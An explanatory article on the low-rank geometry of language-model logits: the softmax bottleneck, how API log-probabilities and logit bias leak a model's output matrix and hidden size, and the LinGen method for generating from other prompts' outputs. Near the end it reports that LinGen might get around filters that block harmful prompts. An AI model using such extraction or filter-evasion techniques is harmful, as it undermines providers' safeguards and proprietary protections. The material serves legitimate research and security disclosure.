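# The low-rank structure of language model logits and what it reveals

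## From hidden state to next-token probabilities

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score, called a logit, to every word or piece of a word that could come next. In its last step, it computes these scores by multiplying a list of numbers by a large fixed matrix. The list may have only 4,096 numbers when the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, so the 100,000 scores cannot vary freely. The logits are said to have low-rank structure because they always stay within a small flat region, called a linear subspace, of the space of possible score lists.

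Researchers first treated the constraint as a limit on what a model can express, and called it the "softmax bottleneck" (Godey and Artzi, *Lost in Backpropagation*, 2026). In 2024 two groups used it to study commercial models. Companies often keep the internals of these models secret and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text and receive the model's output. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final matrix of two OpenAI models for under 20 dollars, up to ambiguities that no outsider can remove. At the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the same geometry in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and argued that customers could use it to hold providers to account.

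### One step of generation

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or spaces, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary size, V, is the number of tokens the model can output. The token numbers then pass through the layers of the network, usually a transformer, in which each position can draw on the positions before it. A final normalisation rescales the results, giving one vector per position. Only the vector at the last position, called the hidden state, h, is used to compute the next-token probabilities. Its length, d, is the hidden size.

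The model then uses the output matrix W, which has d columns and V rows, one for each token. To score a token, the model multiplies each entry of that token's row by the matching entry of h and adds up the products. The scores for all the tokens form the vector of logits, z = Wh. W is fixed after training, so the text affects the logits only through h.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. A customer-service system has the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please" in front of it and four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. The hidden size is 2 and the hidden state is (1.0, 0.5). The row of W for "look up" is (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three logits come to 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (The second includes a small constant, 0.1,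 that belongs to the token and not to the context. Some models add such constants; Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues both write the output layer without them.)

Real models do the same arithmetic with much larger numbers. Carlini and colleagues give the sizes for LLaMA, Meta's 2023 family of open models, and put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of several recent small models, whose vocabularies are far larger.

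| Model | Hidden size d | Vocabulary size V | V divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 32,000 | 3.9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 7.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3,072 | 200,064 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2,560 | 248,320 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 262,208 | 102 |

The ratios in the bottom rows are high partly because these models are small, and smaller models tend to have shorter hidden states. But V exceeds d in every row. In Gemma 3 4B, the output matrix alone holds 671 million numbers, about 17% of the model's nominal size.

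Inner layers vary a great deal, but Godey and Artzi point out that the architectures under study all end with a single linear map followed by a softmax. An argument that relies only on this last step therefore requires almost no knowledge of the rest of the network.

### Softmax, and the constant it removes

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

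pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In the customer-service example, the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 19.125, gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

Adding the same number c to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and their sum by exp(c), and this factor cancels. For example, the logits (12.5, 11.35, 11.0, 9.0) give exactly the same probabilities as (2.5, 1.35, 1.0, −1.0), so we can't tell from the probabilities alone which of the two vectors the model computed.

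Taking logarithms shows how much survives. The log-probability of a token is

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the subtracted term is the same for every token. In the example it is log 19.125, or about 2.951, so the log-probabilities are −0.451, −1.601, −1.951 and −3.951. They are the logits moved down together by one amount, which an outsider does not know. The differences are intact: the first two log-probabilities differ by 1.15, and so do the first two logits. This difference between two tokens' log-probabilities, the log-ratio, is a direct reading of the model's raw scores.

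Finlayson and colleagues describe the lost constant as a shift along a diagonal line in logit space, which changes every coordinate by the same amount. All points on that line give the same probability distribution. To pick one point from each line, they subtract the average log-probability from every log-probability. In the example, this gives 1.5375, 0.3875, 0.0375 and −1.9625. Subtracting the average logit from the original logits gives the same four numbers, so they can be computed from the probabilities alone.

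The same ambiguity applies to W. Kadav and colleagues show that subtracting one fixed vector from every row of W shifts all the logits for a given hidden state by the same amount, so the predictions don't change. They tested this on six models with a plain linear output layer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of distance between distributions, was at most about one billionth between the predictions before and after. Nobody can therefore recover the component shared by all rows of W from probabilities alone, however many they collect.

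### Choosing the token

Software called the decoder uses the probabilities to pick one token and adds it to the text. The whole step then runs again. In ordinary sampling, the decoder picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so in the example it would deny the request about once in fifty tries.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. The decoder divides all logits by a number T before the softmax. In the Hydari and Iqbal example, setting T = 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely token from 0.637 to 0.869. Setting T = 2 lowers it to 0.453 and raises the probability of the least likely token from 0.019 to 0.079. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero, but T = 0 itself would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts this setting handles it as a special case. Top-k and top-p sampling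 exclude less likely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

None of these settings changes h or W. Dividing by T rescales the logit vector without changing its direction, and anyone who knows T can undo it. A single sampled token, however, gives little information about the distribution it was drawn from.

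### What an API may return

Every text API returns sampled text, and some return only that. Many have also offered numbers from the step before sampling, for ordinary commercial reasons.

The simplest measure is the log-probability of each token that the decoder picked. Summing these over a passage gives the log-probability of the whole passage, which developers use to rank alternative answers. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) also suggests using them as a confidence score. In one of its examples, a model sorts news headlines into four categories. It assigns a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra to "Art" with a probability of 97.23%, while two clearer headlines get 100%. A publisher could send the doubtful ones to a human editor. The guide warns that these probabilities measure certainty, not correctness. In another example, models were asked whether an article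 on Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer two questions that it only partly covered. They answered "True" for one and "False" for the other, both with a probability over 99%.

Top-k log-probabilities cover the k most likely tokens at each position, including those the decoder did not choose. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for Google's customers, Dong (2025) has a model label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The model gives "Neutral" a log-probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293. Dong proposes treating a small gap between the top two as a sign of ambiguity (here the gap is large, at 4.8) and using the runners-up for autocomplete. The guide gives Google's limit on k as 20. OpenAI's limit was 5 in 2023. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's main interfaces,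 now also gives 20, but warns that support for parameters differs between models. Twenty values are a small fraction of a vocabulary of 100,000 or more tokens. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial model whose API returned all the logits.

With logit bias, the customer sends the API numbers to add to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and the extremes ban a token or force the model to choose it. OpenAI's help page shows how to keep a model from finishing "Once upon a" with "time", which takes two entries because "time" with a space in front is a different token from "time" without one. Smaller values make a token more or less likely. For example, a bias of 5 encourages "microwave" in a sentence about reheating soup.

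A bias changes the probabilities in an exactly predictable way. In the customer-service example, adding 2 to the logit for "ask for clarification" raises its probability from 0.142 to 0.550. Its log-ratio to "look up the order" rises by exactly 2, from −1.5 to 0.5, and the log-ratios among the other three tokens do not change. So a customer can use a bias to bring an unlikely token into the visible top k, read its log-probability there, and subtract the bias. Some providers may no longer allow customers to combine biases with log-probabilities in this way, since OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues alerted them.

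### Planes, rank and singular values

The remaining ideas come from linear algebra, and a three-dimensional example is enough to show them. Take a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden size of 2, and let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A hidden state (a, b) then produces the logits (a, b, a + b). These points all lie on the plane through the origin where the third coordinate equals the sum of the first two, so anyone who knows the plane can calculate the third logit from the other two.

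The plane is a linear subspace, which means that it passes through the origin and that adding two of its points or scaling one of them gives another point on the plane. A line through the origin is also a linear subspace. Finlayson and colleagues illustrate their paper with this case, using a hidden size of 1 and a three-dimensional logit space.

A basis of a subspace is a smallest set of vectors whose combinations reach every point in it. The two columns of W, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), form a basis of the plane. So do any other two vectors in the plane that do not lie along the same line, such as (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0). An observer who collects two such outputs can therefore determine the plane, but cannot identify the columns of W from the plane alone.

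The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. Suppose the observer records the three outputs (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0) as the columns of a matrix. The third column is the first minus the second, so the rank is 2, and it would still be 2 if the observer recorded a thousand more outputs.

A matrix turns a unit sphere into an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. For the matrix of the three recorded outputs, they are 1.73, 1.73 and 0, so the ellipsoid is a flat disc. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, which rounding errors can increase. If the last entry of the third output were recorded as 0.01 instead of 0, the rank would be 3, but the singular values would be roughly 1.73, 1.73 and 0.003, with a clear drop after the second. The numerical rank is the number of singular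 values clearly above such noise, which is still 2 here.

A model with a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 computes its 100,000 logits by multiplying the 4,096 numbers in its hidden state h by the output matrix W. Its logit vectors therefore lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions, and someone who collects enough outputs may be able to work out the hidden size and calculate logits that the API never returned. W determines the subspace and h determines where each logit vector lies within it, so the outputs may also reveal which model produced them and something about the hidden state behind each one.

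## Why a model's logits lie in a low-dimensional subspace

The limit of d dimensions follows directly from how matrix multiplication works. Multiplying the output matrix W by a hidden state h gives

z = Wh = h₁ × (column 1 of W) + h₂ × (column 2 of W) + …

with one term for each of the d columns. Every logit vector is therefore a combination of the same d columns, and the entries of h are the weights. Combinations of d vectors fill a subspace of at most d dimensions, which proves the bound. They fill exactly d dimensions if W has rank d, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. The proof doesn't depend on how the earlier layers compute h, so a deeper or better-trained network with the same hidden size has the same limit.

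The bound carries over to any collection of outputs. Suppose an observer records the logit vectors for n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden states. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, so Q has rank at most d however large n is. Carlini and colleagues add that the rank is exactly d if W and H both have rank d. For H, this takes at least d prompts, and their hidden states must not all lie in some smaller subspace. (All this concerns the next token only. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) extends the study of rank to longer continuations.)

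The table gives the output matrix of a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden size of 2, along with the model's outputs for the hidden state h = (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Log-probability minus average | Log-ratio to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.244 | −1.412 | 1 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.090 | −2.412 | 0 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.662 | −0.412 | 2 | 5 |
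| D | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.004 | −5.412 | −3 | 0 |

For any hidden state (a, b), the logits for A, B, C and D are (a, b, a + b, −a). C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, and D's is always the negative of A's, so the logit vector always lies in a plane in four-dimensional space.

### The extra dimension in log-probabilities

An observer who sees only log-probabilities cannot use those two equations. In the table, the log-probabilities of A and B add up to −3.824, but C's is −0.412. They differ because the softmax subtracts 3.412 from every logit, and this amount changes from one hidden state to the next.

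In vector form, log p = Wh − c(h)**1**, where **1** is the vector of V ones and c(h) is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Every log-probability vector is therefore a linear combination of d + 1 fixed vectors, the columns of W and **1**, so a matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1. Godey and Artzi give the same proof. The extra dimension appears only if **1** is outside the output subspace. It is outside in the example, because a = 1, b = 1 and a + b = 1 cannot all hold. The four-token model's log-probabilities therefore span three dimensions, and using their rank as an estimate of the hidden size would overestimate it by one.

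The log-probabilities form a surface within those three dimensions, since a hidden state has only two numbers to vary. The surface is curved because the probabilities must sum to 1.

Subtraction removes the unknown shift and the curvature together. One way is to subtract the average, as before (second-to-last column of the table). This is the centred log-ratio transform, or clr:

clr(p)ᵢ = log pᵢ − (1/V) Σⱼ log pⱼ

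The shift cancels, leaving (wᵢ − w̄)·h, where wᵢ is token i's row of W and w̄ is the average row. Because this is linear in h, the centred vectors also lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, inside the hyperplane of vectors whose entries sum to zero.

The clr needs all V log-probabilities, because it uses their average. The additive log-ratio transform, or alr, subtracts the log-probability of one reference token r instead:

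alr(p)ᵢ = log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ)·h

Each log-ratio takes only two log-probabilities to compute. With D as the reference, the log-ratios for A, B and C are 4, 3 and 5. For a general hidden state they are 2a, a + b and 2a + b, so C's log-ratio is always half of A's plus B's, which here gives 2 + 3 = 5. Anyone who has learned this rule from earlier outputs can calculate C's log-ratio from the other two without requesting it from the API.

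### Softmax as a linear map

In terms of probabilities, the same rule is p_C/p_D = √(p_A/p_D) × (p_B/p_D), with multiplication replacing addition and a square root replacing halving. The softmax is a linear map in this sense, although exponentials are not linear in the ordinary sense.

Finlayson and colleagues use a different arithmetic for probability distributions, which goes back to the statistician John Aitchison. "Adding" two distributions means multiplying their probabilities token by token and rescaling the products to sum to 1. Adding (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) gives (0.16, 0.16), which rescales to (0.5, 0.5). "Multiplying" a distribution by a number λ means raising each probability to the power λ and rescaling, so doubling (0.8, 0.2) gives about (0.94, 0.06). The uniform distribution is the zero of this arithmetic, because adding it to another distribution leaves that distribution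 unchanged.

With these definitions, the softmax of a sum of two logit vectors is the "sum" of their softmaxes, and the softmax of λz is λ "times" the softmax of z. This works because exponentiation turns sums into products and multiples into powers, and the rescaling cancels any constant factor. For example, an API's logit bias adds one distribution to another, and a temperature of T multiplies a distribution by 1/T.

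The set of all probability distributions over V tokens is called the simplex. Under Aitchison's arithmetic, the distributions that give every token a positive probability form a vector space of V − 1 dimensions. Distributions that give any token zero probability are excluded because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Softmax is a linear map from logits to this space, so a model's distributions also lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. The clr and alr transforms convert these distributions to ordinary vectors.

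### Log-ratios as a transformed hidden state

Now choose a reference token and d other tokens, and keep the same choice for every prompt. Each log-ratio is the dot product of h with a fixed vector, the difference between two rows of W. Stacking these d differences as the rows of a d-by-d matrix M gives

(vector of d log-ratios) = Mh

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem. An outsider doesn't know M, since its entries come from the secret matrix W, but M is the same for every prompt. If M is invertible, the log-ratios contain the same information as h, in coordinates the outsider doesn't know. Computing them requires only d + 1 log-probabilities.

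In the example, if D is the reference and A and B are the two tokens, the rows of M are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying M by h = (2, 1) gives the log-ratios (4, 3). Anyone who knows M can solve for h, getting 4/2 = 2 for the first entry and 3 − 2 = 1 for the second. Without M, an observer can't find these values, but can still tell whether two prompts led to the same hidden state, or whether one hidden state lies halfway between two others.

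M is invertible exactly when its d rows are linearly independent. For a hidden size of 2, this means the rows of W for the reference and the other two tokens, drawn as points, don't lie on one line. Suppose the model had a fifth token E with the row (0, 0), which is halfway between A and D. With D as the reference, A and E would give the differences (2, 0) and (1, 0). The log-ratios would be 2a and a, so b couldn't be recovered from them.

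A suitable choice of tokens exists unless some non-zero hidden state gives every token the same logit. Adding such a state to h would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so no log-ratio could reveal it. If no such state exists, the differences between rows of W span all d dimensions, so d of them must be independent. In practice, the problem is near-dependence, which leaves M invertible but makes inverting it very sensitive to small errors. When Nazir and colleagues fed log-ratios to another neural network, it performed better with d + 100 random tokens than with the first d in the vocabulary. They suspect that some of the first d have rows that are almost linearly dependent.

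### The argument that language needs a higher rank

Researchers asked whether this constraint makes models worse years before anyone used it to study APIs. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) considered a table with one row for every possible context and one column for every token, where each entry is the token's true log-probability in that context. A model with a plain softmax can reproduce the table only if the table has rank at most d + 1. If the rank is higher, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, no matter how powerful its inner layers are.

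Nobody can measure the rank of the true table, so Yang and colleagues hypothesized that it is high and gave two informal arguments. First, what follows a word depends heavily on context. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in an article on international politics, but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history. Second, a low rank would mean that a few hundred basic patterns, added and subtracted in different amounts, could produce every distribution in the language, and they knew of nothing like such a set in linguistics. Hidden sizes were in the hundreds at the time, while the rank could in principle be as high as the vocabulary size, around 100,000.

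They also built a model that averages the outputs of several softmaxes, which lifts the limit on rank. On Penn Treebank, a standard text dataset with a 10,000-word vocabulary, the log-probabilities of an ordinary recurrent network with vectors of length 400 had rank 400, while those of the new model had rank 9,981. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the actual next word, fell from 57.3 to 54.4 (lower is better). On a much larger dataset with a vocabulary of 100,000, it fell from 42.8 to 37.1. The extra softmaxes gave no benefit in models trained on single characters, where the vocabulary is too small for the rank to be a limit.

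Their most direct evidence comes from varying the number of softmaxes. Going from 3 to 15 raised the rank from 6,467 to 9,981 and lowered the perplexity from 58.62 to 55.97. With 20 softmaxes, the rank stayed the same and the perplexity rose slightly. But the ordinary network, with its own tuned settings, reached a perplexity of 58.95 at rank 400. The model with 3 softmaxes therefore had sixteen times the rank but almost the same perplexity, and most of the gain came with the much smaller rise in rank from 3 softmaxes to 15. Something other than rank may account for part of the improvement.

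Earlier evidence also suggested that a low rank can be harmless. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, cite a 2013 speech recognition system whose developers deliberately reduced the rank of the output layer. This cut the system's parameters by 30–50% without increasing its word error rate.

### Tokens that can never come first

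The constraint also limits how a model can rank tokens. Four tokens have 24 possible rankings, but Grivas and colleagues show that a hidden size of 2 allows at most 12 of them. The example above allows only 10, because A outranks D exactly when C outranks B.

Some tokens may never be able to have the highest logit. The logit of E, whose row is (0, 0), is always the average of A's and D's, so it can never exceed both. Similarly, if a token's row is a weighted average of other rows, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, which can't exceed the largest of them. Such a row lies in the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, but not at one of its corners. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that some word on the hull always gets a higher probability than a word in the interior.

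The effect was large in small recurrent models. The highest probability that a model gave an interior word anywhere in the training text, averaged over 500 such words, was 0.004% with a hidden size of 50 and 0.113% with a hidden size of 200. For words that were not in the interior, the averages were 44.3% and 99.0%. A model based on counts of three-word sequences, which has no such limit, gave the interior words averages of 12.5% or more.

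Demeter and colleagues consider this a separate problem from the softmax bottleneck, since it depends on how the rows are arranged and not on the number of dimensions. The two are still related, because if the hidden size were V − 1 or more, every row would be a corner of the hull except in special arrangements. With a smaller hidden size, some rows can fall inside the hull, but none has to. Even in two dimensions, any number of rows can lie on a circle, and each will be a corner.

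Grivas and colleagues tested whether trained models contain tokens that can never rank first. For each token, they searched for a hidden state that would give it the highest logit. Where a fast search failed, they used linear programming, which either finds such a hidden state or proves that none exists. They found no such tokens in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had them, all from one family with a hidden size of 512. These tokens were mostly rare fragments and encoding noise, and only two were recognisable word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running the same test on two more transformer language models and finding no such tokens.

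These tokens are unlikely at realistic sizes, even if the rows are random. For a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens with random rows, Grivas and colleagues expect none once the hidden size exceeds 30. Current models have hidden sizes in the thousands, so this defect probably matters little for them in practice, though many also have larger vocabularies than most of the models tested in 2022.

### What the bottleneck costs in practice

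A model may be able to rank each of two tokens first but be unable to make both likely while ruling out the others. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, point out that a single hidden state can't be close to all the plausible next words if the rows of other words lie between them. For example, if tokens A and D are equally likely, token E must be just as likely, so the model can't split its prediction evenly between A and D while ruling out E. More training data would not help unless training moved the rows of W.

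*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the high-rank hypothesis on real text to see how often this kind of conflict matters. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia family of open models, and counted which tokens followed each string. He then fitted a softmax of rank 2,560, the hidden size of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, directly to these distributions. Each string's hidden state was fitted freely instead of being computed by a network. The fit came far closer to the true counts than even the largest trained Pythia models did, so the rank limit cannot explain most of their error on this sample. Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for a larger sample, since Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training.

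This result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' theorem, which concerns exact agreement on every token, including those with probability one in a billion. Izzo measured total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tokens. Errors among very unlikely tokens barely affect it.

A model needs few dimensions to match the probabilities of only the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi prove that a hidden size of 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, as closely as desired, for a vocabulary of any size. If the tokens' rows lie on a circle and h points towards one of them, making h longer raises that token's probability from 1/V towards 1, through every value in between. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend this to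 the m most likely tokens and show that even a random output matrix can get their probabilities right for fairly large m. They doubt that the bottleneck significantly limits large models, but *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026) still describes it as partly impeding what models can express in practice. On the evidence so far, the bottleneck seems to affect mainly the tail of unlikely tokens and unusual combinations of likely ones.

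The low rank may do more harm during training. For each prediction, the training procedure computes how the error would change with each of the V logits. These V numbers, the logit gradient, must pass back through W to reach the other layers, and only the component within the output subspace gets through. Godey and Artzi found that the lost component was 95–99% as long as the full gradient in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. Because the two components are perpendicular, when the lost component is 98% as long as the gradient, the remaining one is about a fifth as long. Output layers that raise the rank of the log-probabilities do not solve this problem, since the gradient must still pass through a hidden state of d numbers.

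An experiment on learning used eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same inner layers, and restricted the rank of the output layer to values from 32 to 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 needed only about a sixteenth of the training data to match the final loss of the model with rank 32. There was still a visible gap between the models with ranks 2,048 and 4,096. The experiment can't show whether a lower rank hurts by limiting what the model can express or by limiting what it can learn from, because it restricts both.

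A second experiment does separate them. Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text is one token repeated, which a transformer with a hidden size of 2 could in principle predict almost perfectly. They trained a model with a hidden size of 576 on it. Learning became harder as they enlarged the vocabulary. With 131,072 tokens, the model failed to learn the repetition properly at any learning rate they tried, although each token had appeared about 300 times in training.

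## Low-rank structure across whole continuations

The limit of d dimensions applies only to the next token. In October 2025, Golowich, Liu and Shetty reported in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that models' logits are also approximately low-rank across longer continuations. A fairly short list of numbers could therefore summarise everything a model predicts after a prompt. Someone who knew the model's outputs for enough other prompts could estimate its outputs for a new one.

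### The history-by-future matrix

The researchers arrange a model's logits in a matrix. Each row corresponds to a history, which is a text the model has already processed. Each column pairs a future, which is a possible continuation, with a token that might follow it. The entry is that token's logit after the history and the future, minus the average logit, as in the clr.

For example, two histories could be "Anna is a pilot." and "Anna is a surgeon.", and the future could be "Every morning she drives to the". A good model would have a high entry for "airport" in the first row and for "hospital" in the second. When the future is empty, the columns hold the ordinary next-token logits. If the columns cover every future up to some length, a single row contains everything a decoder needs to generate text of that length from that row's history.

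The output matrix W does not guarantee that this larger matrix has low rank. The V columns for one future have rank at most d, but each additional future can add up to d more. Suppose a model has two tokens, a hidden size of 1 and the output matrix (1, −1). Its inner layers set the hidden state to 1 if the last ten tokens of a text repeat the first ten, and to 0 otherwise. All its logit vectors lie on one line. But if the first ten tokens are the history and the last ten are the future, each row has non-zero entries only for the future that matches its history. No row is a combination of the others, so the rank is 1,024, the number of possible histories.

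An appendix to *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* gives a general version of this argument. Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas (2026), in *ReFoRM Reading Group*, slides for a Stanford seminar, also note that low rank can fail for transformers in the worst case. (When Nazir and colleagues combine outputs from several steps to recover hidden prompts, they need only the one-step limit.)

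### How quickly the singular values fall

Golowich, Liu and Shetty tested whether real models have the larger structure, using five open models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. Four were transformers, and the fifth, Mamba, was a state-space model. The histories and futures were fragments of Wikipedia text, up to 10,000 of each. Each passage supplied either a history or a future, so most pairs joined unrelated texts.

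With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the full matrix would have 10 trillion entries, so the researchers kept only the 50 most likely tokens after each future. Keeping 200 tokens, or 50 random ones, gave similar results.

In every trained model, the singular values fell roughly according to a power law, with the i-th one close to C/i^α for some constants C and α. The exponent α determines whether a matrix of fixed rank can approximate the whole. The best approximation of rank r keeps the r largest singular values and drops the rest. Its squared error, added up over all entries, is the sum of the squares of the dropped values:

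C² × [1/(r+1)^(2α) + 1/(r+2)^(2α) + …]

If α is above 1/2, this sum stays finite however many terms it has. The error, as a share of the matrix's overall size, then falls in proportion to r^(1/2−α), and the rank needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the matrix's dimensions. If α is below 1/2, the sum grows without limit as the matrix grows, so the rank must grow in proportion to the number of rows. With α = 0.374, for example, capturing half of the squared total requires a rank of about 6% of the number of rows, or 60,000 for a million histories.

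The table gives the measured exponents. The last column follows from the formula and assumes that the power law continues indefinitely.

| Model | Exponent α | Increase in rank that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1b | 0.573 | 13,000 times |
| Gemma-1b | 0.565 | 43,000 times |
| Mamba-1.4b | 0.563 | 60,000 times |
| OLMo-1b | 0.561 | 86,000 times |
| OLMo-7b | 0.536 | 230 million times |
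| OLMo-1b before training | 0.374 | No fixed increase is enough |

On other kinds of text, including web pages, code and mathematics, OLMo-1b's exponent ranged from 0.539 to 0.598.

All the trained models have exponents slightly above the threshold. A fixed rank would therefore be enough in principle, but the last column shows that an accurate approximation could require an enormous rank. The claim also depends on extrapolation, because nobody can compute the matrix for all possible texts. The researchers found nearly the same power law in smaller parts of each matrix, which supports the extrapolation. But the fitted exponent tends to decrease slightly as the sets of histories and futures grow, perhaps because the first few singular values distort the fit. For OLMo-7b, a further decrease of 0.04 would put the exponent below the threshold.

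They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token distributions and those of the approximation. This measure is less strict, since errors in the logits of very unlikely tokens barely affect it. The average divergence fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500, again at about the same rate in smaller parts of the matrix.

The untrained model's exponent suggests that models learn the structure. Across OLMo-1b's training checkpoints, the error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early on and then rose slowly towards its final value. The researchers don't know why. The text itself may be part of the explanation, since Izzo found that real next-token distributions are close to low rank. However, he looked only at single steps.

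### Relationships between prompts

If a matrix has far more rows than its rank, many rows are linear combinations of others. Each row of this matrix corresponds to a prompt, so each combination relates prompts to one another. In the simplest case, two prompts have nearly equal rows. For example, the row closest to that of a fragment about an airstrip in Nigeria came from a fragment about a Canadian air base.

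These relationships seem to depend mostly on the histories. Golowich, Liu and Shetty shuffled all the tokens among the futures, turning them into nonsense, and recomputed the low-rank approximations. The relationships between histories stayed largely the same. They also overlapped substantially between every pair of trained models, including Mamba and the transformers.

Others have used this linear structure to study fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on new examples. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) uses it to explain how a dataset can change a model's behaviour in ways that no single example reveals. Lecture notes from MIT describe a similar mechanism, in which many weak correlations in the data add up.

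### Generating text from other prompts

The researchers' LinGen procedure uses these relationships to continue one prompt, the target, by combining a model's outputs for other prompts. It first finds a weight for each of the other prompts so that the weighted sum of their rows is close to the target's row over many futures. To generate each token, it appends the text generated so far to each of the other prompts, runs the model on them, and sums the resulting logits using the same weights every time. It then applies the softmax and samples.

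OLMo-1b continued 50 Wikipedia fragments by 15 tokens, five times each, using 40,000 other histories. In a harder version, the researchers shuffled the tokens among these histories and among the futures used for fitting, so that both were nonsense. The table gives the KL divergence from the model's true predictions, summed over the 15 tokens.

| Method | Ordinary histories | Nonsense histories |
|---|---|---|
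| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| LinGen with weights fitted to the next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b from an earlier stage of training | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| OLMo-1b limited to the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |

LinGen's error is about 0.19 per token with ordinary histories and 0.33 with nonsense histories. Weights fitted only to the next token worked well for the first token, but the text soon went off course. This is the best evidence that the structure goes beyond the one-step limit.

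Even with nonsense histories, the continuations reflected information from the target. After a fragment about an Oklahoma radio station, one continuation read "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio", though others were less fluent.

The researchers suggest that LinGen could get around filters that block harmful prompts, because the model never receives the target while generating. However, it does receive the target earlier, when they fit the weights by running the model on the target followed by each of 10,000 futures. They expect that a different, perhaps weaker, model could supply the weights, but left this for future work. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every generated token requires running the model on all 40,000 histories.

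### Exact logit rank

Golowich, Liu and Shetty begin their theory with an idealised case. A model has logit rank r if its history-by-future matrix has rank at most r for every choice of histories and futures. Unlike the hidden size d, which is part of the architecture, r depends only on the model's behaviour over whole texts.

They prove that a model has this property exactly when it can be written as a simple kind of recurrent network, the input-switched affine network (ISAN), which Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017. An ISAN has a state x of r numbers. It samples each token from softmax(Bx), where B is a fixed matrix, and then replaces x with A_z x, where z is the sampled token and each token has its own matrix A_z. The proof uses a version in which the matrices may also vary with the position in the text.

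An ISAN with an r-dimensional state produces a logit matrix of rank at most r. After a history, the ISAN has some state x, and each token of a future multiplies x by a known matrix, so the logits after any future are a linear function of the same r numbers. Conversely, to build an ISAN from a matrix of rank at most r, choose r histories of each length whose rows span all the others. The state is the list of weights that expresses the current text's row in terms of these rows. Adding a token z changes the weights linearly, and the matrix of that change is A_z. The proof requires centred logits, since raw log-probabilities are not linear in the state.

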